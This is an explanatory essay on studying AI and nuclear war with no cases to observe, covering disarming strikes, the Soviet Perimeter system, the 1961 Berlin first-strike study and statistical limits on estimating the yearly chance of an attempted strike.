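# Studying AI and Nuclear War Without Cases: Missing Data, Speculation, Simulation and Wargaming

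## Nuclear forces, disarming strikes and the AI systems at issue

Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear war ask whether AI will make the use of nuclear weapons more or less likely, and how. Their field grew out of the study of nuclear strategy and shares its main difficulty, a shortage of events to study. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, when no other country had any. Since then no state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war, let alone used one to try to disarm another nuclear power, and no two nuclear powers have fought a war in which AI played a large part. Researchers therefore argue from theory, analogies with earlier technologies, imagined scenarios, calculations and games. Most of the terms needed to follow their arguments come from the Cold War.

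### What a disarming strike would have to destroy

An attack on cities aims to kill people and wreck an economy. Counterforce means attacking an opponent's military forces instead, above all its nuclear forces. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference book on Russian forces edited by Pavel Podvig, gives a rule of thumb for the distance within which a warhead destroys its target: R = k × q^(1/3). R is the distance in kilometers, q is the explosive yield in megatons, and k depends on how tough the target is. For city buildings k is 4, and for a missile silo that can withstand 100 atmospheres of pressure it is 0.4. A one-megaton warhead therefore wrecks buildings out to 4 kilometers but has to land within 400 meters of the silo to destroy it. Doubling either distance takes eight times the yield, so counterforce depends on accuracy, which is useful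 only if the attacker knows where the target is.

A disarming strike is a counterforce attack meant to destroy so much of an opponent's nuclear arsenal that it cannot retaliate effectively. The strike fails if the opponent keeps its second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, the policy analysts Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy named three ways to take that ability from a nuclear peer, an opponent that could plausibly retaliate with its own nuclear weapons. An attacker could destroy the weapons, cut the communications leaders would use to order retaliation, or build missile defenses good enough to stop whatever survived.

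States protect their nuclear weapons in different ways. Opponents usually know where missile silos, which are underground launch tubes, are located, so states protect them with thick concrete and build many of them. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which they move often and hide under netting, under bridges and in tunnels. Submarines are the hardest to find because seawater blocks radar and they can stay underwater for months. Britain relies on them alone. Bombers are easy targets on the ground, but crews can get them into the air if warned of an attack. Much of this protection depends on notice. In a crisis, a government can scatter its trucks, send docked submarines to sea and load its bombers, but an opponent may read those steps as preparation for an attack.

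A state that doubts it could retaliate has a reason to fire first. Strategic stability means that no side feels that pressure, even in a crisis. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses the term in a way that allows for war, but only if somebody deliberately chooses it. Viktor Surikov, who spent three decades building and testing Soviet missile systems, described the opposite situation to an American interviewer in 1993. He said the basic Soviet posture was preemption, because the leaders who really understood their own systems did not trust them to survive an attack. Nine months earlier, Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet rocket forces, had told the same interviewer that the Soviet side had no intention of striking first and was preparing only to launch once it detected an attack.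 *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) includes both interviews, but they don't settle which man was right.

Weapons that survive are of no use unless someone can order their launch. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn, direct and restrain nuclear forces. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes the American system's "always/never rule", under which the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never go off otherwise. The system's boundaries are blurry. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to the retired general John Shanahan (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and many conventional sensors and networks feed into them.

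### Where AI could come in

Horowitz uses "artificial intelligence" to mean the use of machines for tasks that people once believed required human intelligence. Most current interest is in machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Nuclear forces have used rule-based automation since the 1960s, so the useful category is wider than machine learning. A nuclear-relevant autonomous system is any system that performs a task bearing on nuclear war with little or no human action. Six such tasks come up repeatedly.

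Early warning is the oldest of these systems. In 1983 the Soviet Oko system signaled incoming American missiles, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. Oko used no machine learning, but a modern version might use it to recognize launches in sensor data. The time available is short, as Korobushin put the satellite warning at about 30 minutes before impact and the radar confirmation at about 14.

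Tracking hidden forces is the task most closely tied to disarming strikes. Task Force Ocean, a program of the US Office of Naval Research, set out to collect ocean data and train algorithms on it to track better than humans. AI used for decision support is closer to the leader who would order a launch. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions, with a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a presidential launch decision.

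Automation can also extend to launch authority. In the United States, a human has to start an Emergency Action Message, the coded order to fire, and automated equipment then delivers it to commanders in the field. The Soviet Perimeter system, described below, automated more of this process. Uncrewed delivery systems remove people from the weapon itself. One example is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Vladimir Putin described in 2018, though Horowitz reports continuing controversy over how far its development has progressed.

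The last category is conventional weapons that could affect nuclear forces. An algorithm that picks targets for conventional missiles might select a communications hub that also carries nuclear orders. The side that loses the hub may not know whether it faces a conventional campaign or the start of a disarming strike. Shanahan worries about a less obvious case, in which image-recognition software from a conventional military program, such as the Pentagon's Project Maven, shapes what nuclear decision-makers believe without their knowing it.

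People often discuss these tasks together as "AI in nuclear weapons", which causes confusion. Automated transmission and uncrewed delivery can remove humans from the launch. The other four tasks change what humans know, how long they have to think, or how safe they feel. A promise to keep humans in charge of launch decisions, such as the one Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in November 2024, places almost no limits on those four.

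### Perimeter

The nearest thing to a historical case of automated nuclear launch is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which Soviet engineers designed so that the country could retaliate even after an attack had killed its leaders. Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, described it to American newspaper readers on the basis of interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. In his account it works like this:

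1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the top military body, sends a message containing part of the missile unlock codes to a radio bunker south of Moscow. This switches the system on.
2. Devices at the bunker check for two things: a break in communications with the General Staff, and nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If they register both, the equipment puts together a launch order, complete with codes, and transmits it through a buried antenna to sites as far as 600 miles away.
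4. Special rockets at those sites record the order and launch themselves on paths that cross the Soviet missile fields.
5. For about 30 minutes the rockets broadcast the order to the nuclear missiles below, which fire without any action by their local crews.

Blair traced the sequence to a test on November 13, 1984. A communications rocket took off from Kapustin Yar and relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test range in Kamchatka. US intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and took them for something routine.

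The rockets existed and worked, but the sources disagree about step 3, and whether a person has to act between the sensors' detection of an attack and the launch order. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. Korobushin, in the interview that Hines and colleagues published, said that light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger the system without anyone pushing a button, though it was switched off outside a crisis. Surikov said that he and his subordinates had designed such a trigger and that two of his superiors had approved it. By his account, Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and nobody ever built it.

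*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* supports Surikov. It reports that planners considered an automatic mode, dropped it because they might be unable to stop it once it was running, and by all indications never deployed it. It also reports that a human in a command center has to order the rockets to launch. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe an intermediate version in which the machine checks the sensors and the link to Moscow, then gives launch authority to a junior official in a protected bunker.

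Surikov's version seems more likely. He was describing his own design, he had no obvious reason to play it down, and the chapter in Podvig's book reaches the same conclusion. But both interviews are recorded only in summaries from notes, and the Russian government has never opened the system to inspection. The difference matters because RAND analysts listed a false alarm in Dead Hand as one of three main pathways to inadvertent nuclear war, and that pathway is much more dangerous if no human has to approve a launch.

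### Two expectations about AI and stability

People also disagree about what Perimeter's automation is for. It looks like a doomsday machine to most readers, but Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces, and another veteran told the magazine *Wired* that its purpose was to calm their own side, according to an extract in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who knows that retaliation is guaranteed can wait to see whether a warning is false. There is a similar disagreement in the wider debate about AI.

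People who expect AI to make nuclear war more likely point first to speed. If algorithms let one side win a conventional war in hours, the other side may decide in advance to launch on warning, before any warhead has landed, or to give junior commanders authority to fire. They also worry about error. There are too few real nuclear attacks to train a warning algorithm on, so engineers would have to use simulations, and an adversary might feed the system false signals. Its operators might also trust it too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias, and an officer in Petrov's position might then believe a false alarm. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid missed, and they followed its bad advice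 even when other, entirely accurate evidence contradicted it.

The third worry is that AI could make nuclear arsenals vulnerable. If it could reliably find mobile launchers and submarines, a state that depended on them would feel pressure to use them before it lost them. Shanahan accepts that AI could improve warning and help inspectors verify arms control agreements, but thinks the risks of faster decisions and less human involvement probably outweigh these benefits.

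Critics think this argument assumes that militaries and leaders would be very foolish. Militaries want their weapons to work, and leaders dislike giving up control over the most destructive ones, so critics doubt that they would entrust early warning to software they cannot test. They add that tired, angry and badly trained humans make mistakes too. An algorithm that recognized a launch sooner would give the president extra minutes to decide, and an uncrewed submarine or aircraft that could stay out for months might strengthen the second strike of a country with few weapons. Critics also doubt that finding a mobile launcher means being able to destroy it, since it may have moved by the time a missile arrives.

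Much of the disagreement rests on guesses about whether leaders would use the minutes saved by AI systems to think or lose them again to faster attacks, and whether frightened governments would deploy the systems before the systems were ready.

Horowitz, who sets out both positions, writes that it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how better algorithms will affect nuclear stability, because militaries have only begun to adopt them. He instead offers a theory of how trust in a new technology changes over time. At first, people overrate the technology and rely on it too much. Later, often after accidents, they trust it too little. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance. Both positions could therefore be right at different times. He also predicts that states confident in their second strike will take fewer risks with AI, while states that feel vulnerable,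 such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, will be more tempted to take them.

The prediction is sensible, and Surikov's testimony fits it, because the men who considered an automatic trigger were the ones who doubted their forces could survive. Russia today fits less well, since it has one of the two largest arsenals and is still the country most associated with uncrewed nuclear weapons. Horowitz explains this by Russia's weakness in conventional forces. That is plausible, but a theory is harder to disprove when it allows a second kind of weakness to count where the first is missing. He calls his model notional and leaves the prediction to be tested against future evidence.

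### Internal and external validity

Without cases, researchers have to produce evidence by other means, and two standard questions help in judging that evidence. Suppose a driving school wants to know whether practice on a simulator makes better drivers. It flips a coin to assign each new student to ten hours on the simulator or ten hours of ordinary classes. Afterwards, everyone drives the same closed course, and the simulator group hits fewer cones.

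Internal validity is the degree to which a study shows that the factor it varied caused the difference it found. The school's study does well on this measure because the school used a coin toss to assign students to the simulator. If the students had chosen for themselves, the keen ones might have picked the simulator, and they might have hit fewer cones even without it. External validity is the degree to which the finding holds outside the study. Nobody yet knows whether these students will do any better on a motorway at night in the rain.

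Researchers can study nuclear crises experimentally by randomly assigning players or respondents to different versions of a scenario. Schwartz and Horowitz turned to experiments because historical data on automated nuclear threats do not exist and case studies of nuclear coercion often cannot isolate causes. But nobody in this field has been able to check experimental results against real nuclear crises, as a driving school could check its teaching by counting its students' accidents over a year.

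## Why no nuclear-armed state has tried to disarm another with nuclear weapons

Since 1945, no nuclear-armed state has used nuclear weapons to attack the nuclear forces of another nuclear-armed state. This category is broader than disarming strikes, because one warhead on one missile base would count even if the attacker left the rest of the arsenal alone. Several events come close enough that people cite them as precedents.

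| Event | Did it take place? | Nuclear weapons? | Aimed at the nuclear forces of a nuclear-armed state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | Yes | Yes | No, Japan had none |
| White House first-strike study, 1961 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Soviet soundings about China, 1969 | No | Hinted at | Yes, at weapons facilities |
| Israeli attack on Osirak, 1981 | Yes | No | No, Iraq had none |
| Attacks on Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Yes | No | No, Iran had none |
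| Ukrainian attack on Russian bombers, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Iranian missiles at Dimona, 2026 | Yes | No | No, at a research center |

### Attacks that took place

The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki shows that a government at war was willing to use nuclear weapons when nobody could retaliate with them. Japan had no nuclear forces to destroy, so the bombing is a poor guide to what a government would do if its enemy had nuclear weapons of its own and could retaliate.

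Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor from the air in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Both attacks used conventional bombs, and neither Iraq nor Iran had a nuclear weapon. US and Israeli forces began a second, longer campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026 (Al-Monitor, 2026). Five months later, experts in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) judged that the key sites were badly damaged but that Iran might still hold enough enriched uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing. The attackers had a good idea where most of it was. CBS News' *2 Iranian strikes on towns near Israel's main nuclear research center* (2026) reported that international inspectors placed the bulk of the stock under rubble at Isfahan. A strike to disarm a nuclear-armed state would have to do better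 than this within minutes, against weapons that the victim could fire back.

Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases on June 1, 2025 came closest to an attempt to disarm a nuclear-armed state in its choice of targets. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* reports that Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and launched them from trucks at five bases. The targets included Tu-95 bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and it was not trying to disarm Russia. Russia had been using the same bombers in its conventional war, and the Ukrainian analyst Oleksii Izhak argues in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s nuclear shield is cracking — and it’s Moscow pulling trigger* (2025) that this made them legitimate targets.

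The attack did little to reduce Russia's ability to retaliate. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* estimates that Russia has about 330 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) on land, 192 missiles on submarines and 58 strategic bombers. Destroying every bomber would still leave about 522 missiles.

Sources disagree about how much damage Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers did. Missile Matters reports a Ukrainian claim of 41 aircraft destroyed and says that analysts at Jane's confirmed at least 22 destroyed or heavily damaged. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, also cites Ukrainian assessments, but gives at least ten bombers destroyed and 41 aircraft damaged in all. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* found no sign in satellite images or video that Ukraine had destroyed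 any Tu-160s, one of the bomber types it claimed to have attacked. A government that had just tried to disarm an opponent would need a reliable count almost immediately to know what retaliation to expect.

Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) concluded that attacks like this, within a local conventional war, will not provoke Moscow into a nuclear response. One attack can't support such a general rule, but further Ukrainian attacks have continued to test it. In November 2026, Ukraine said it had hit five more warplanes, three of them carriers of hypersonic missiles, according to International Business Times' *Ukraine Says It Hit Five Russian Warplanes Deep Inside Russia* (2026).

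In the other relevant event of 2026, Iranian missiles hit the Israeli towns of Dimona and Arad on March 21 and injured more than 100 people. WYSU (2026) reported that Iranian media described the target as Israel's main nuclear research center nearby, though the International Atomic Energy Agency had no reports of damage there. Most governments believe Israel has nuclear weapons, but its presumed arsenal did not prevent the attack. However, Iran was already being bombed and had less to lose than a government deciding whether to start a war.

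### The Berlin study of 1961

The best-documented proposal for a disarming strike comes from the Berlin crisis of 1961, when the Soviet Union demanded a settlement over the divided city by December. The American war plan, SIOP-62, allowed little except a massive attack on military bases and cities together. The National Security Archive (2011) put the expected deaths at 108 million in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China, which American forces would have hit even if China had stayed out of the war.

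Carl Kaysen (1961), a Harvard economist working at the White House, asked in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* whether a president would really order this after losing a battle in Germany. He proposed a small surprise attack on the Soviet bombers and missiles that could reach the United States. He began with 88 aim points: 46 bomber bases, 26 staging bases where bombers would stop on the way to America, and 16 points at missile sites. The staging bases could wait for a second wave, which left 62. Of those, 21 lay close enough to another target for one bomber to hit both, so the first wave needed 41 bombers. Kaysen allowed for losing a quarter of the force on the way, which raised the number to about 55. They would enter Soviet airspace at low altitude from many directions, and all their bombs would fall within 15 minutes.

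Kaysen thought the raid would kill between 500,000 and a million Soviet citizens and had "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success". He called the 25 percent loss rate "quite arbitrary", and it assumed that Soviet air defenses would shoot down nothing. He acknowledged that there might be more missile sites than he had counted, that some bombers might be in the air with weapons on board, and that missile submarines might be at sea. Even a few megatons reaching American cities would kill between 5 and 13 million people, because so many people lived in New York and Chicago. Kaysen's table listed each Soviet ICBM with a seven-megaton warhead, so one or two surviving missiles could have killed that many.

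President Kennedy received a summary on September 19. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) describes the questions sent to the military the same day, including whether an attack could spare cities and whether a limited first strike was feasible. The next day General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, told Kennedy that if general atomic war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the key Soviet nuclear targets. Kennedy did not comment on the advice, but he asked how long the Soviets needed to launch their missiles.

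The answer, which came a week later, was that Soviet crews would need up to three hours to launch from routine standby, with cold equipment and empty fuel tanks, but five to ten minutes if they were on alert with missiles fueled. Kaysen's 15-minute raid might therefore have caught the missiles before launch on an ordinary day, but he had designed it for a war over Berlin, when Soviet crews would probably have been on alert.

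General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied in October by defending the existing plan. Burr reads his reply as a tacit rejection of the limited strike, but not of striking first, which remained an option in American planning. Six days after Lemnitzer's reply, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dropped his deadline.

### The Soviet soundings of 1969

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. On March 2, 1969, its troops attacked a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island, killing about 50 soldiers, according to *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001). Fighting spread along the border over the following months. In August, Boris Davydov, a KGB officer under diplomatic cover, asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear weapons facilities.

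American officials disagreed about what he meant. The State Department treated the question as a curiosity and put the chance of an attack at less than fifty-fifty. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security assistant, wrote on a staff memo that the "Soviets would not ask such questions lightly". The French foreign minister thought that Moscow was trying to "scare China stiff" and so force it to negotiate.

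If that was the aim, the threats worked. A study by CNA, a US defense research organization, describes the episode as a rare case of nuclear threats succeeding. China dismissed the early ones, but took them seriously after the director of the CIA told reporters in late August that Moscow was sounding out other governments. It agreed to talks a few weeks later, but its leaders then began to fear that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. They left Beijing, and on October 18 they put the country's small nuclear force on full alert for the only time in its history.

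The Soviet Union never attacked, so 1969 does not meet the first condition of the definition. The case also exposes a problem with the word "peer", which covers only opponents that could plausibly retaliate. It is doubtful whether China could in 1969. If Soviet forces had destroyed its few weapons on the ground, researchers could have taken that success as evidence that China had never been a peer, and the claim that "no state has ever disarmed a nuclear peer" would have remained true by definition.

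The definition doesn't fully explain the absence, because a state could attack a peer and fail, and no state has tried. But limiting the count to peers excludes the weak arsenals that an attacker would find most tempting. Counting every nuclear-armed state includes the Soviet Union from 1949, China from 1964 and North Korea from 2006, each of which faced a much stronger opponent in its early years as a nuclear power.

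### When a strike might have worked

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States had the only nuclear weapons, so it had no nuclear-armed rival to disarm. Its best opportunity probably came in the next dozen or so years. Soviet forces were even smaller in the early 1950s than in 1961, but the United States had no satellite photographs until 1960 and would have struggled to find those forces. By the time of the 1961 Berlin crisis, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had about 20 ICBM launch pads, and Kaysen believed that every target on his list was "soft", meaning poorly protected against blast.

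The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) dates mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, from the late 1950s. Kaysen's study suggests that the Soviet Union gained that ability a few years later. But he gave a US first strike a fair chance of substantial success, which was far from a guarantee that it would prevent all retaliation.

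The opportunity for a disarming strike closed as the Soviet Union built silos and sent more submarines to sea, though it may have reopened slightly. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours in an interview on AI and deterrence that the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines better between the 1960s and the 1980s than people commonly acknowledge, but never well enough for such a strike. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2006 that the United States could conceivably destroy the long-range arsenals of Russia or China. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they went further and called nuclear deterrence "neither automatic nor permanent", because new technology was making arsenals harder to hide and protect.

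Small arsenals have been vulnerable for much longer. In a review of that article, *Article Review 88*, Jan Ludvik (2017) points out that their survival has always been uncertain and that stronger enemies have contemplated attacking them. None of those enemies launched a disarming strike, so some states have probably had a workable way to disarm a weak nuclear power and chosen not to use it.

### Five explanations

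Fear of retaliation is the most familiar explanation, and the Berlin papers support it well. Kaysen estimated that a few megatons from a Soviet force of 1,000 to 2,000 megatons would kill 5 to 13 million Americans. Kennedy's question about launch times makes most sense if he was worried about retaliation. The attacks on Iraq and Iran also fit, because they came before either country had a bomb. In China's case, the feared retaliation need not have been nuclear. The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, reportedly said that China would answer a Soviet attack with a war that would "know no boundaries", and a ground war with China would have been daunting with or without nuclear weapons. Ludvik considers this kind of conventional deterrence the main reason small arsenals have not been attacked.

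People who stress technical infeasibility say that no government has tried a disarming strike because none has been able to carry one out. The Foundation for American Innovation describes a successful strike as nearly impossible, since the attacker does not know where every launcher and submarine is and cannot hit silos before their missiles leave. Winter-Levy adds that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, and that nobody can rehearse an attack on all of an opponent's submarines at once. This explanation overlaps with fear of retaliation, because leaders fear retaliation largely when they expect the strike to be incomplete. The two differ over how effective a strike has to be before a government would consider it. A government that could expect to destroy 99 percent of an arsenal might be tempted if infeasibility is the main barrier, but the remaining 1 percent would still be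 enough to stop it if the main barrier is fear.

The nuclear taboo is the belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong or shameful whatever the military result. The best evidence for it comes from wars against opponents without nuclear weapons. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, although neither opponent could have retaliated in kind. Skeptics reply that North Vietnam had nuclear-armed supporters and that guerrillas make poor nuclear targets. Ludvik offers evidence closer to the missing case of a nuclear strike to disarm a nuclear-armed state. In past crises, governments that considered attacking an enemy's nuclear arsenal tended to strongly prefer conventional weapons. A taboo could explain that preference, but so could practical worries about fallout or how other governments would respond.

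Some of the people involved showed little sign of a taboo. General Power recommended a first strike to the president in person. In September 1969 the Soviet military attaché in Tehran told an American that Moscow "would not hesitate to use nuclear weapons" if China attacked with major forces, and Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet official at the United Nations, spoke in similar terms that month. It is hard to tell whether the Soviet officials meant what they said. If Moscow was trying to frighten China, they had good reason to sound ruthless to Americans who might pass the message on. Shevchenko also portrayed himself as much less hawkish in the memoir he published after defecting.

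Perhaps governments have lacked a motive. A strike might destroy an opponent's weapons without settling the quarrel. In June 1969 the State Department's Soviet specialists doubted that Moscow would attack, because military action could not "permanently remove the Chinese military threat". China could rebuild its bombs and would still have its army and a long border with the Soviet Union. When China agreed to talk, Moscow got much of what it had been asking for. Khrushchev likewise removed the reason for a war over Berlin before Kennedy had to choose. Lack of motive is a weaker explanation for restraint at the height of a crisis, when a leader may expect the other side to shoot first. Kaysen's proposal was meant for a war that was already going badly.

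The last explanation is luck. A nuclear strike may have been quite likely at several points and simply not happened. CNA concludes, for example, that the Chinese alert of October 1969 greatly increased the chance of accidental or inadvertent escalation. Kaysen described how a false alarm could also lead to a strike. If American bombers took off and turned back after six hours, they would need about eight more on the ground before they could fly again, and commanders who knew this might refuse to accept that any alarm was false. False alarms did occur later, including the Soviet one of 1983. Luck is compatible with the other four explanations, since leaders may have feared retaliation and still come close to war by mistake.

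### What would change if AI could find the weapons

All five explanations fit a record with no nuclear attacks on nuclear forces, so we cannot tell from the record which is right. But they lead to different expectations about AI, so researchers can disagree about the future even when they agree on the history.

If nuclear-armed states have held back mainly because a disarming strike was infeasible, the danger of one would rise if AI made mobile launchers and submarines much easier to find. The Foundation for American Innovation reasons this way. It expects that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could make military hardware so cheap that a leading country could build the means for a disarming strike before its rivals could respond.

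If fear of retaliation is the main reason no nuclear-armed state has tried to disarm another, the effect of an AI system that locates enemy weapons depends on whether leaders would trust it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nikita Lalwani imagined telling a president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and asked whether he would believe it. A president who thought there was a 5 percent chance that the system had missed a submarine would be in much the same position as Kennedy. The weaker side might still be frightened, because it would not know how confident its opponent was.

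A strong taboo against using nuclear weapons would restrain an attacker even if it could find every enemy weapon, but the taboo doesn't cover conventional weapons. Ludvik notes that precise conventional weapons can now destroy hardened targets such as missile silos, and a government that would never use a nuclear weapon first might be willing to use those. Accurate nuclear weapons could also weaken the taboo. Lieber and Press argue, in Ludvik's summary, that an attacker can now use low-yield warheads and explode them high enough to avoid fallout, so a first strike would kill far fewer civilians. Kaysen made a cruder version of this argument in 1961, when he compared his proposed raid with a plan that would have killed over half the Soviet population.

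If nuclear-armed states have not tried to disarm each other because they lacked a motive, better sensors would matter less than relations between the countries. But vulnerability can create a motive, because each side may want to strike before the other does.

If the world has mostly been lucky, AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even if no leader wants a disarming strike. More alerts and less time to check them would be enough. Better warning systems could lower the risk.

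### What the archives could settle

Documents can help explain this restraint if they record what leaders asked before rejecting a disarming strike. A leader held back by fear of retaliation or doubts about feasibility would ask how many enemy weapons would survive, while one held back by a taboo should refuse without asking, or refuse even if the answer is "none". Records of near-accidents can help show whether luck played a part.

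By this test, the 1961 papers are stronger evidence for fear of retaliation and infeasibility than for moral restraint. Kennedy received the idea, and the questions that followed were largely about whether it would work. The concern for cities and for countries outside the war suggests that moral limits shaped which attacks the White House was prepared to discuss, but nobody in these papers rejects a first strike on principle. But censors cut many passages from Kaysen's memo, including three-quarters of one page, and the only record of Kennedy's September 20 meeting is brief and doesn't mention the limited strike, though the participants may have discussed it. Officials may also give technical reasons in writing for a decision they made on moral grounds. Leaders who found a strike unthinkable would probably not have commissioned a study, and historians could easily mistake the absence of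 records for a lack of motive.

The 1969 crisis might be a better test, because China's arsenal was so small that fear of nuclear retaliation should have been weaker. The American files mostly record what outsiders guessed. In an assessment reproduced in the Nautilus Institute's *1969 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000), US Pacific Command interpreted the Soviet build-up on the border as either a precaution against China or preparation for a strike on its nuclear capability. The Chinese writer Liu Chenshan has since claimed that Washington stopped the attack by threatening nuclear retaliation, a claim Robert Farley discusses in *1969 Sino-Soviet War*. If true, it would make fear of retaliation the explanation, but the documents that Burr published do not support it. In them, officials worry about seeming to collude with Moscow, and one White House analyst writes that a limited war between China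 and the Soviet Union would be "by no means a disaster" for the United States.

Burr wrote in 2001 that Soviet archives might someday show whether Davydov was trying to intimidate China, testing the American reaction to a real plan, or both. Minutes showing that Soviet leaders had a plan their generals expected to work, and records of why the leaders rejected it, would help more in deciding among the five explanations than anything in the American files.

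## What zero cases can and cannot tell us

New documents might explain why governments have held back, but they can't provide an example of a disarming strike. The zero-case problem is the difficulty of learning about an event that nobody has observed. Panda and Reddie (2026) call it the "0-n problem" in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* because there are no nuclear wars between states to observe. That count excludes 1945, when only one side had the bomb.

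### Attempts and successes

The question "how likely is a disarming strike?" combines how often a nuclear-armed state would attempt such a strike on another with how often an attempt would succeed. There is some evidence about the first, because for decades states could have tried and none did. There is no direct evidence about the second, because there are no attempts to count. The lack of attempts is almost no evidence about the odds of success, unless states held back because they had assessed their chances and judged them poor.

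*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) begins with a remark by the British defense official Michael Quinlan that there is "no empirical data beyond 1945 about how events may run" after nuclear use. More years of peace will not provide that data.

Estimating the chance of nuclear war requires knowing how often disarming strikes are attempted, since even a failed one is a nuclear war. Leaders consider the chance of success before deciding whether to strike, so if AI made success more likely, attempts would probably become more frequent too. But the record so far comes from leaders who mostly had reason to expect failure.

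### A ceiling on the yearly chance of an attempt

Suppose the chance of an attempt is p in every year, and that what happens in one year has no effect on the next. The chance of getting through a year without an attempt is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians start to doubt a value of p when it would produce a record this quiet less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value that escapes doubt is therefore the solution of

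(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The Soviet Union became the second nuclear power in 1949, so n is 77 in 2026 and p is about 3.8 percent a year. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, and a true chance of zero would fit the record better.

A record of 77 years without an attempt is strong evidence against a high yearly risk. If the chance had been 10 percent every year, the odds against such a record would have been more than 3,000 to 1. But the record is much less useful for telling small risks apart. It would occur 46 percent of the time if the yearly chance were 1 percent, and 93 percent of the time if it were 0.1 percent. The record is only about twice as likely at the lower risk, although a 1 percent chance implies roughly one attempt a century and a 0.1 percent chance roughly one in a thousand years.

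The choice of starting date makes little difference. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman begins the era of nuclear deterrence in 1955, which would raise the ceiling to 4.1 percent. He also points out that a probability of nuclear war makes no sense without a stated period. For example, a yearly chance of 3.8 percent adds up to 32 percent over a decade.

A single best estimate requires an assumption about p made before looking at the record. Laplace's rule initially treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n years with no attempts it gives 1/(n + 2), which is 1/79 or about 1.3 percent. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point, puts more weight on values close to 0 and 1. It gives 0.5/(n + 1), or about 0.6 percent. The two estimates differ by about a factor of two on the same evidence because the numerator of each fraction comes entirely from the starting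 assumption. Laplace's rule also implies that in 1949, before any evidence, the chance of a strike that year was 50 percent, which few people would accept.

| What is counted | n | Ceiling | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years since 1949 | 77 | 3.8% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Years since 1955 | 71 | 4.1% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Crises, if there were 20 | 20 | 14% | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| Years with AI, if only three count | 3 | 63% | 20% | 12.5% |
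| Attempts, to find the chance of success | 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The bottom row is the second unknown. With no attempts, the formulas return whatever the analyst put in.

### Counting crises instead of years

A year in which nobody considered a strike is weak evidence of restraint. It may make more sense to count only the crises in which a leader might have ordered one. If there were 20 such crises, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 14 percent on the chance of a strike in each.

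The ceilings of 14 percent per crisis and 3.8 percent per year describe the same history. With twenty crises in 77 years, 14 percent per crisis works out to about 3.6 percent a year. The two counts lead to different forecasts, though. If crises became twice as frequent, someone who counts crises would double the yearly ceiling, while someone who counts years would leave it unchanged because they expect next year to be like the average past year.

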